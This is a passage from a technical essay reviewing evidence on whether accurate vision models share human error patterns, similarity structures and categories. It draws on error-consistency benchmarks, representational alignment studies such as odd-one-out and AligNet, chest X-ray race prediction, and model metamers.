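Much of the evidence comes from model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues describe in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They built it from 85,120 answers given by 90 people in a darkened laboratory. For each answer, a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. Networks trained on ImageNet choose among its 1,000 categories,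 so the researchers merged the relevant ones (all the dog breeds, for example) into the same 16.

The pictures are deliberately difficult because people make too few mistakes on clear photographs for a useful comparison. Twelve of the 17 sets contain ordinary photographs distorted to varying degrees, for instance with added noise or lower contrast. The other five contain sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures restyled as paintings, and cue-conflict images.

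A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the fraction of an observer's answers that name the shape, counting only answers that name either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96, and most networks trained on ImageNet score far lower. Because the measure ignores answers that name neither, a network can have a high shape bias while recognising very few of the pictures. A network with a high shape bias may also do poorly on other tests. In the 2021 study, stronger adversarial training increased the shape bias of a ResNet50 but made it worse at handling random noise, and rotating the pictures 90 degrees halved its accuracy.

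In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether better ImageNet classifiers make mistakes more like people's. They compared 16 convolutional networks with people on four kinds of picture. As ImageNet accuracy increased, error consistency rose for silhouettes, fell for ordinary photographs, and did not change for cue-conflict images or line drawings. Only the fall fits the worry about superhuman AI, but it rests on two people, and both they and the networks got about 96% of those photographs right. With so few mistakes to compare, the arithmetic limit is severe, and a handful of pictures can decide the result.

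All the networks in that study made very different mistakes from people. On cue-conflict images, pairs of people averaged 0.331. ResNet-50 scored 0.068 with people, while AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080. The similarity was already low before networks became more accurate, so greater accuracy could not have reduced it much.

By 2021, the best of 52 tested models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distorted sets. Models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as much data often made more human-like mistakes, though a considerable gap remained. Klein and colleagues later recalculated how similar the mistakes were, with confidence intervals, and found that people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data can't show which of two closely ranked models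 is more human-like. A vision transformer trained with CLIP's method of matching images to text ranked first. Two adversarially trained ResNet50s were among the top six, which fits the earlier finding that a network of this kind came closest to the human feature-importance maps.

### Blurring the picture

Wolff and colleagues found that a large part of the gap depends on the picture the model receives. They started with Imagen, which generates images and can also classify them. Its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest then on record, and some researchers thought that learning to generate images had made it see more like people. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail.

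To test whether this could explain the result, they blurred the pictures shown to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 without changing the model itself. This openly available model was trained by CLIP's method and does not generate images.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
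| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between the model's agreement with humans and humans' agreement with each other, and it raised the model's shape bias to the human level. It also increased error consistency in almost every other model tested, though the increase usually shrank once the blur passed a certain strength. An algorithmic search for the best filter also found one that keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail.

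Their explanation is that the eye's optics and early visual processing also discard fine detail, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second. The best blur roughly matched published measurements of people's sensitivity to detail when images appear that briefly, and a filter built from those measurements did almost as well, at 0.365. On this account, some of the disagreement came from comparing people who had only glimpsed an image with models that had all its pixels.

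However, blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. A closer match in accuracy allows a higher kappa, and Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models generally scored best when their accuracy was near that of people. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail made error consistency worse, but it also reduced accuracy drastically, so it is not a clean control. A filter that lowered accuracy to 72% without removing fine detail would show how much of the improvement comes from matching accuracy alone.

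Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could achieve on the benchmark. It peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and approaches 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. (The peak is higher than the human average of 0.43 because an ideal set of answers can match the majority wherever individuals differ.) They believe the trade-off isn't only arithmetic, since a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't, but a model could outperform people on this benchmark by using the same features for longer than 200 milliseconds, or with fewer lapses of attention. The harmonised networks trained to use human features also show that, at lower levels, accuracy and resemblance to people can rise together.

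### Models that outperform people

Vision models now train on billions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred or noisy, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) were concerned that the older distortions had become too familiar. For *LAION-C*, they designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, including mosaics made of other photographs and a checkerboard of extreme light and dark squares. They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best model reached 67.5% accuracy, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. That model belongs to the EVA family, like the four that outscored the human panel on ImageNet.

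Error consistency (kappa) between models and people varied widely, up to about 0.4. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that models had become better without becoming more human-like, and suggested that "superhuman" now means less human. The scores are not enough to support these claims. Each person saw different pictures, so there is only one human answer per picture and no way to calculate how well people agree with one another. A score of 0.4 might be far below human-human agreement or close to it. A high score was also impossible for some distortions. On the checkerboard pictures, the top model was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, which limits their kappa to at most about 0.06.

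Pictures that Li and colleagues covered with small stickers give stronger evidence that models use a different method from people. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly more often than people do. Li and colleagues think these models use the parts of the background that still show. If so, the models choose the same category people would, but relying on the background would mislead them if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

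Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones such as versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way people organise parts into wholes, and one of their four tasks was to recognise solid black silhouettes. Ten people had done this task in an earlier study, and the researchers used their answers to calculate human-human agreement, which was 0.489.

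Thirty-four of the 45 models recognised the silhouettes more accurately than the people, who averaged 71.9%. Of these, 30 had a lower error consistency with people than people had with one another, typically about 78% of the human figure. The other four matched or exceeded the human figure: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). A model can therefore outperform people on this task and still make human-like mistakes. GPT-5.4 Pro is the clearest case because it was also the most accurate of all 45, at 85.1%. SigLIP, an image encoder, was nearly as accurate (83.8%) but scored only 0.365, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain its lower consistency.

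The sample is small, with 80 silhouettes and ten people. Each silhouette accounts for 1.25 percentage points of a model's accuracy, and the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are mostly 15 to 20 points wide. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have intervals wholly above the human average, and GPT-5.4 Pro is the only one of the four human-like models among them. The people also saw each silhouette for only 200 milliseconds, while the models had no such limit, so the comparison is only with people's accuracy at a glance.

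People also varied a great deal, with kappa between two people ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, the least typical scored 0.313 and the most typical 0.616. Of the 34 models, 31 agreed with the panel at least as well as its least typical member did. The study supports the conclusion that most of these models are less typical than the average person, but not that their mistakes fall outside the human range. It also can't reliably rank the four leading models or show that any of them is more human-like than people.

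### Does the gap grow with accuracy?

*More Accurate, Less Human* found somewhat higher error consistency with people in more accurate models, contrary to what its title suggests. The rank correlation across all 45 models was 0.38. Among the 34 models that were more accurate than people, error consistency was flat, with an average kappa of 0.41 for the 11 least accurate and 0.40 for the ten most accurate. Newer versions of the same product did not move steadily in either direction, with Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scoring 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.39.

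Another reason to doubt a steady trend is that the ranking of models depends on how hard the pictures are. A given setting for blur and a given setting for contrast have no common scale, and most earlier studies simply averaged over them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead graded each distortion by how much it harmed human performance. If $\bar{l}_d$ is people's average accuracy on the distorted pictures and $\bar{l}_u$ their average on undistorted ones, both on a logit scale (which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%), the grade is

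$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $s_u$ is the standard deviation of their accuracy on undistorted pictures, on the same scale. Applied to the model-vs-human data, this produced four groups, ranging from pictures that were about as easy as undistorted ones to pictures on which people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out when they ranked the models, since nobody's mistakes mean much there.

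On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures. On very difficult pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and those of convolutional networks had almost nothing in common with human ones. Models trained on both images and text did well on both groups of pictures. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. The level of distortion tested could therefore determine whether the progress from convolutional networks to transformers appears to have made mistakes more or less human.

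Most models make different mistakes from people, and did so well before they reached human accuracy. Better models' mistakes have sometimes become more like people's, particularly with more training data or with text. The evidence therefore doesn't show mistakes diverging steadily as accuracy rises. Kappa has to fall close to perfect accuracy, but that fall isn't evidence about how a model sees. The first claim in the argument about superhuman AI is considerably weaker for mistakes than for image features.

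### From mistakes to categories

Even a large and growing mismatch in mistakes would be indirect evidence about categories, because error consistency records only whether an answer was wrong and not what the answer was. Athreya and Malladi show that their version of kappa can be written as

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(m, h)}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where, for each picture, $m$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $h$ is the share of people who are right. Kappa is high when the model tends to fail on the pictures that many people get wrong. They describe it as a measure of whether a model and people find the same pictures difficult. Two people who agree completely about what a chair is will struggle with different photographs of chairs if one is short-sighted and the other colour-blind.

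The blurring experiment shows the same thing in a model. OpenCLIP's weights, and so its rule for turning pixels into categories, stayed the same, but its error consistency was 0.28 with one version of the pictures and 0.37 with another. Changing only the input closed more than half of the gap, so its size is a poor guide to how far the model's categories differ from ours.

SigLIP makes unusual mistakes, but its representations preserve human categories. It is an encoder, so it outputs a representation of an image, not a label. Athreya and Malladi used representations of labelled silhouettes to build a prototype of each of the 16 categories, then assigned each new silhouette to the nearest prototype. This simple procedure found the correct category for 84% of the silhouettes and matched people's most common answer for 75%, although SigLIP's mistakes were less typical than those of most of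 the people. The categories could therefore be decoded from the representations, as probing requires, at least for silhouettes of 16 familiar kinds of thing.

An observer's wrong labels can help show how it groups things into categories. A model that grouped animals very differently from people might mistake bears for boats, where people mistake them for dogs. Xu and colleagues measured how often two observers who are both wrong about a picture give the same wrong answer. On moderately distorted pictures, several models agreed with people on wrong answers nearly as often as people agreed with one another. Some distortions seem to mislead people and models in the same way. At very low contrast, observers often failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers, so agreement about which pictures are hard does not guarantee agreement about labels.

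These results fit Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that a network's overall pattern of confusions between objects becomes more like that of primates as training compute grows. A model can learn that dogs look more like wolves than like chairs and still misclassify different photographs of dogs from the ones people do. Similarly, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that newer models that handle both images and text made fewer errors of every kind in open-ended descriptions of scenes, including failures to recognise objects. The only kind of error that remained significant suggested that these models sometimes rely on different parts of the image from people.

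Systematic mistakes could still reveal a difference in categories. A model that called every wolf a dog, even in clear photographs, would draw the boundary between them in a different place from people. But the benchmarks offer few chances to see this, because they use broad categories, and Li and colleagues removed photographs that contained objects from more than one category or required special cultural knowledge. These choices keep the correct answer beyond dispute, but they exclude some of the cases in which two slightly different concepts of "dog" would give different answers. The tests so far give little reason to think that accurate models have lost the central, familiar part of such categories, but they provide much less evidence about borderline cases.

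## Are human categories still present in models that use different features?

More accurate ImageNet classifiers have tended to rely on different image features from those people use, but they may still sort photographs into the same categories. Different features can identify the same category if each is reliable. For example, a birdwatcher who recognizes wrens by their song can agree about every wren with one who recognizes them by their cocked tail, but someone who relies on the hedge where wrens nest will eventually misidentify a bird.

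The most direct check is to test whether a linear probe can decode human categories from a model's representation and whether those categories are related to one another there as they are for people.

The probe test is almost trivial for the categories a standard classifier learned in training, because its last layer is itself a linear function of the representation before it. If the classifier gives 85% of new ImageNet photographs the same labels people did, a linear rule can recover most of those labels from that representation. In this respect, greater accuracy brings a model closer to human categories, whatever features it uses. It is less obvious whether a model keeps human categories it wasn't trained to predict, or whether it can recover them from evidence people can't see.

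### Reading a label that experts cannot see

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a given racial group than to a random patient from outside it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On chest X-rays the networks' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images.

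The researchers then looked for the image features responsible, but no single region, level of detail or anatomical difference explained the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with only a ninth of the image. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize them as X-rays.

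Later studies point to how hospitals take the X-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, showed that a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which discards all anatomical structure, carries some of the information about race. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identified technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, as major contributors to the networks' success. *RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a method for describing in words how sets of medical images differ, also attributes most of that success to non-biological confounders.

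If that is right, the networks may resemble the birdwatcher who goes by the hedge. Their predictions match patients' labels as long as hospitals keep taking X-rays in the usual ways, but could go wrong if those practices changed. The tests at other hospitals make it unlikely that the networks rely on one hospital's quirks, but they don't rule out reliance on practices that many hospitals share.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on race labels, so they showed that the label is recoverable from the pixels, but not that a model trained for another purpose would keep that information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They trained a linear probe on the second-to-last layer of CheXzero, a model that had learned from chest X-rays and written reports without disease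 or race labels. On 480 X-rays balanced by age, sex and race, the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, did only slightly better than guessing. The comparison was uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task.

Race is much harder to recover from a model trained only to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it and added a new output stage, which predicted race with an AUC of 0.64. Gichoya and colleagues had reached 0.94 with the same type of network, on X-rays from the same collection, by training the whole network on race. The two studies selected their images differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that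 training for diagnosis left most of the information about race out of the representation, or at least made it hard to read, even though the images contain it.

A model may not use a label in its decisions even if the label can be read from its features. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found that race was about as readable from disease classifiers as from a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The disease classifiers had apparently not learned much about race to make their diagnoses.

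The X-ray studies show that a model can use unfamiliar features and still have human categories. The radiologists perceived none of the evidence that the networks used, yet the networks' answers matched human labels for race very well. But race is an unusual test case, because nobody can label it by looking at an X-ray. For categories that people do apply by looking, like "dog" and "chair", researchers can also compare how people and models arrange the categories.

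### The odd one out

A probe tests for one label at a time, so researchers borrowed a task from psychology to study how concepts relate to one another. A team led by the psychologist Martin Hebart used THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object with everyday English names. They showed people photographs of three different kinds of object and asked which was least like the other two, collecting 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people disagree, even an ideal predictor could match only about 67% of their answers, while guessing would match 33%.

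A network can do the same task without any further training. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are its representations of two photographs, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The researcher finds the most similar pair among the three photographs, and the third is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's odd one out matches the person's choice.

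Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied this test to a wide range of vision models. Odd-one-out accuracy barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy ($r = 0.099$) and did not consistently rise when ImageNet models were made wider or deeper. The training objective mattered more. Networks with the same architecture scored quite differently when trained on different objectives. Models trained on images with text, or on much larger collections of labelled photographs, generally matched human choices more closely.

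These results don't suggest that models steadily diverge from how people organise objects as they become more accurate. Among ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was unrelated to how closely a model's organisation of objects matched people's. Among models trained on images and text, the more accurate ones agreed with people somewhat less, but after the researchers adjusted each model's representation, the more accurate ones agreed slightly more.

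### What a linear transformation can recover

The adjustment consisted of multiplying every representation by a single matrix $W$, chosen to fit human answers. The similarity of two photographs then becomes

$$S_{ij} = (W x_i) \cdot (W x_j)$$

and the model assigns a probability to each pair being the most similar of the three:

$$p(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

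Training adjusts $W$ to maximize the probability of the pairs people chose, with a penalty on large entries in $W$, and leaves the network unchanged.

For example, suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, one that is high for animals and one that is high for leafy green textures. A lizard on a branch is (1, 3), a leaf is (0, 3) and a dog is (1, 0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 9 for the lizard and the leaf but only 1 for the lizard and the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If $W$ triples the first number and divides the second by three, the pictures become (3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The lizard and the dog now have a similarity of 9, and the leaf is the odd one out, as it would be for most people. Even before the change, when the model grouped the lizard with the leaf, a linear probe could have read "animal" from the first number.

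Muttenthaler and colleagues tested $W$ on objects not used to fit it, and agreement with people rose substantially. The same matrix also improved agreement on two other datasets, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together. It had therefore captured something general about how people compare objects, beyond the task it was fitted to.

Success of this kind shows that the representation already contained the information needed for more human-like similarities, in a form that a linear operation can extract. $W$ can stretch, shrink and mix the directions in a representation, but it can't separate two photographs that the model represents identically. The human arrangement appears only after someone has used a large set of human judgements to choose which directions to emphasise, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself arranges objects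 in a human way, or whether it uses those directions when it makes decisions.

Some disagreement remained after the transformation. The models trained on images with text, and a very large classifier trained on three billion photographs, all matched between 60% and 61.5% of human answers. A statistical model fitted directly to those answers matched about 64%. The text-trained models performed similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap. However, they tried only linear transformations, so the models may have contained some of the missing structure in a form that $W$ couldn't recover.

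The statistical model also divided human similarity judgements into 45 dimensions, most of them easy to name, so they could be used to check which concepts the networks captured. Animals and food were easy to recover from the networks' representations, while sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were harder, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet. For most networks, a linear formula could predict the dimensions that mattered most to people with an $R^2$ above 0.7, explaining over 70% of the variation. The fit worsened for less important dimensions.

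The weak spots seem to come more from narrow training than from high accuracy. The text-trained models and the very large classifier did much better than all the others on sports-related objects. A crown and a sceptre don't look much alike, and ImageNet training does little to make a network group them, but captions written by people often put them together.

### Adding the missing hierarchy

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that models differ from people mainly in how they represent broad categories. The models captured similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish, which are both animals but look very different. In one classifier, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar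 colours, textures or backgrounds. *Nature* later published the work.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. A classifier gains a lot by learning to tell a dog from a wolf, but if it already recognises dogs, fish and mushrooms, it gains nothing by placing the dog closer to the fish than to the mushroom.

The remedy, AligNet, starts with a teacher model. The researchers built it by adding a linear transformation and a constant to the text-trained encoder SigLIP. They fitted these to the estimated probability of each possible human answer on THINGS, so that the teacher would be uncertain where people were. The teacher matched 61.7% of human answers, against their estimated ceiling of 66.7%.

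Next they used the teacher to produce far more judgements than they could have collected from people. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's similarities, then repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and a third from another. For each trio, the teacher supplied the probabilities $p_T$ that each pair was the most similar. The researchers then retrained other vision models, the students, to produce similar probabilities $p_S$, by minimising

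$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} \text{KL}\big(p_T^{(s)} \,\Vert\, p_S^{(s)}\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta^{*} - \theta \rVert^2$$

KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $B$ is the number of trios in a batch. The last term penalises moving the student's weights $\theta$ far from their original values $\theta^{*}$, which helps preserve the fine distinctions the student has already learned.

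To test the result, they collected Levels, a new set of judgements from 473 people. Some trios contained objects from broadly different categories, some contained three objects from the same category, and some tested whether an observer noticed the boundary between two categories.

| Type of comparison | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
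| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary between categories | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The human scores are how often one person agreed with the majority of the others, while the models' scores are how often they agreed with the majority of people. A model can exceed the human score because individuals sometimes give unusual answers, so a higher score doesn't mean the model captures the categories better than people do.

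The scores before retraining are the most relevant to whether models lose human categories. ViT-B, a vision transformer trained as an image classifier, scored 36.1% on broad comparisons, barely better than guessing. Yet all the ordinary classifiers scored at least 82% on boundaries between categories, and the best, ViT-L, scored 93.7%. They separated familiar categories as well as people did but missed most of the higher-level structure that connects them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that also accept images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models but scored well below the retrained ones.

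Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On the broad comparisons, the original models' uncertainty correlated weakly or not at all with how long people took to answer (at most 0.18). After retraining, the correlation was about 0.5.

The human arrangement also helped with other tasks. When the researchers gave models one labelled example of each category and tested them on ten collections of photographs, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. Retraining also helped on tests where the examples of a category differed from those in training, and it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. As with the networks trained to use human image features, making the models more human-like did not generally reduce their performance.

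AligNet shows that models can acquire a more human hierarchy, but not that every student already had one. The teacher, SigLIP, needed only a linear transformation, so it already contained much of the relevant information. The students' weights changed throughout, so training may have built part of their hierarchy from scratch. Both stages also depended on people being able to judge which objects are alike, and the researchers note that these judgements vary between individuals and cultures.

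### Similar choices for different reasons

People and a model can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind these choices by applying the same statistical method to 4.7 million human answers and to 20 million answers calculated from VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. The method scores each object on a set of dimensions, and the scores together predict which objects count as similar. Most scores are zero and none are negative. The researchers found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

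Two experts judged whether each dimension was visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "related to food"), a mixture or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while far more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed a similar tendency, though it was weaker in the text-trained CLIP.

The overall similarity patterns of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, but some dimensions that appeared to match covered different things. One VGG-16 dimension seemed to represent animals, yet it was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and wire mesh. Heatmaps and artificially generated images, both standard methods for interpreting networks, seemed to confirm the human names for VGG-16's dimensions. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers looked for pictures that scored high on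 a human dimension and low on the network's matching one, or the reverse.

A researcher who names part of a network after looking at a few typical examples could easily make this mistake. But VGG-16 may still represent "animal". The method looks for the dimensions that best explain the network's similarities, whereas a probe searches the whole representation for any direction that matches a human label. A network can mix animals with cages in the dimension that contributes most to its similarities and still contain the information needed to separate them. The task may also exaggerate the difference, because people can use everything they know about an object, including its purpose, while an image classifier has learned only from photographs and their labels.

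### The axes of human perception

Newer models can also reproduce much of the structure in how people compare things by appearance. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories. They asked several vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For models that only produce representations, they measured the distance between each pair's vectors. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space where similar rocks were close together.

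Such a space has no natural axes, so the researchers rotated and rescaled it to fit the axes of human perception as closely as possible. They then calculated how well each rock's position on an axis matched its position in the human space. They also used each space to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 examples.

| Source of the space | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Variation in human classifications explained |
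|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| EVA02-E (CLIP method) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| Human similarity ratings | – | – | – | – | 83.5% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's classifications better than other people's similarity ratings did, probably because the human ratings were noisy, as most pairs had ratings from only one or two people. When the researchers added five further properties of the rocks to the prediction, the advantage almost disappeared, with 92.8% for GPT-4o and 92.1% for the human ratings. Hue was the weakest axis for most models, but GPT-4o's correlation on it rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions instead of eight for its space, so the information about colour was present but spread over more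 dimensions.

EVA02-E belongs to the family of models that outperformed the human panel on ImageNet, yet it came close to people on three of the four axes in the table. Overall, it did much better than ResNet-50, an older and less accurate classifier. Larger models also tended to match human similarities more closely, with some exceptions.

These findings concern one kind of object, and the researchers caution that matching axes don't prove that people and models rely on the same parts of an image. A vision-language model is also trained on a lot of human writing, so its ratings may partly reflect what it learned there about how people compare things. The model would still be a good source of human-like judgements, but its ratings would be weaker evidence that it organises its visual representation the way people do.

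### Decodable categories, differently organised

Human categories can still be decoded from models that use different features. Classifiers that rely on unfamiliar features still separate the categories people taught them, and linear probes can recover most of the important dimensions of human similarity judgments from models not trained to reproduce them. Some information is lost, as with sports objects in ImageNet models and race in disease classifiers, but the models' training can explain both cases. Accurate vision models therefore give little reason to expect probes for familiar categories to fail on ordinary photographs. Photographs unlike those people labelled are a harder test, because a model's rule could differ from the human one there.

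The worry has more support when it comes to how models organise categories. Many models arranged objects differently from people even when they separated individual categories well, and the largest gap was in the broad groupings that people find obvious. A model with a readable "dog" concept may therefore not treat dogs as a kind of animal in the way people do. But the mismatch did not grow consistently with accuracy, richer training data reduced it, and a modest set of human judgements was enough to correct much of it. None of these studies compared feature-importance maps and similarity judgements across the same models, so it is unknown whether unfamiliar features cause the unfamiliar organisation or both result from how the models were trained.

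## Does a category learned from human labels stay the same on inputs people did not label?

A model can agree with people on every image they have labelled and still disagree with them about which other images show dogs. The disagreement then appears only under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those that people labelled. This version of the worry is harder to dismiss than the earlier ones, because most of the evidence for shared categories so far comes from recognisable pictures of familiar things.

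### Images that a network confuses with a photograph

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical to a person. For example, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look just like pure yellow light. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks, building on *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019).

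To make a model metamer, they run a natural photograph $x$ through a network and record its representation $h(x)$ at one layer. They then take an image $x'$ of random noise and work out how changing each pixel would bring its representation closer to that of the photograph. They adjust the pixels slightly and repeat many times, leaving the network's weights alone, until the distance between the representations is close to zero:

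$$\frac{\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

They keep the result only if the two images match far more closely than two random images do and the network gives both the same label. Once one layer matches, all later layers match too, because they work from its output. A probe on any of those layers must therefore give the same answer for both images, whatever concept it is for. Earlier layers need not match, so a probe there might still tell the images apart.

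In each experiment, about 20 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers matched at early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers matched at deeper layers, and at the deepest it was close to the one in 16 expected from guessing. This happened with five standard ImageNet classifiers and with five networks pretrained on larger datasets. Many of the metamers looked like noise to people, but the networks classified them as reliably as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks that recognise spoken words.

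Adversarial training made metamers significantly easier to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Modifying AlexNet to smooth its internal signals before shrinking them made metamers from intermediate layers much easier to recognise, but helped little at the last layers. The smoothing prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. Training on restyled pictures to reduce texture bias, the tendency that cue-conflict images measure, made no difference.

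Much of the mismatch seems to come from quirks of individual networks, rather than from a non-human way of seeing that all of them have learned. Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the metamers they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. These results don't suggest that high accuracy causes the problem, because AlexNet, which is far less accurate than modern classifiers, also has late-layer metamers that people can't recognise.

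Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this idea on a wider range of architectures, including vision transformers. Late-layer metamers made from a single network were still unrecognisable. But when they switched between four convolutional networks every ten steps to make one image match the representations of all four, the result often looked like the original object. Other networks recognised about 42% of these late-layer images, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Groups of standard transformers did not show this improvement, so the mismatch also affects newer designs. However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognition mainly with other networks, not with a new panel of people.

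Metamers show that a network's category can include images that no person would put in it. They don't show that the network will misclassify photographs, because a camera is extremely unlikely to produce a metamer by accident. Metamers matter more when a process searches for inputs that get a particular label. Suppose a planning system tries thousands of actions and keeps whichever one a probe labels safe. Its search could find the unusual cases where the probe's label differs from the one people would give, even if the labels match in every case that arises naturally.

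The comparison with people is also incomplete because nobody can compute a person's metamers, which would require access to all the relevant brain activity. Individual people may therefore have metamers that others do not share. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such idiosyncratic metamers, since fairly simple changes to networks removed many of them.

### Predicting human labels from patterns people can't see

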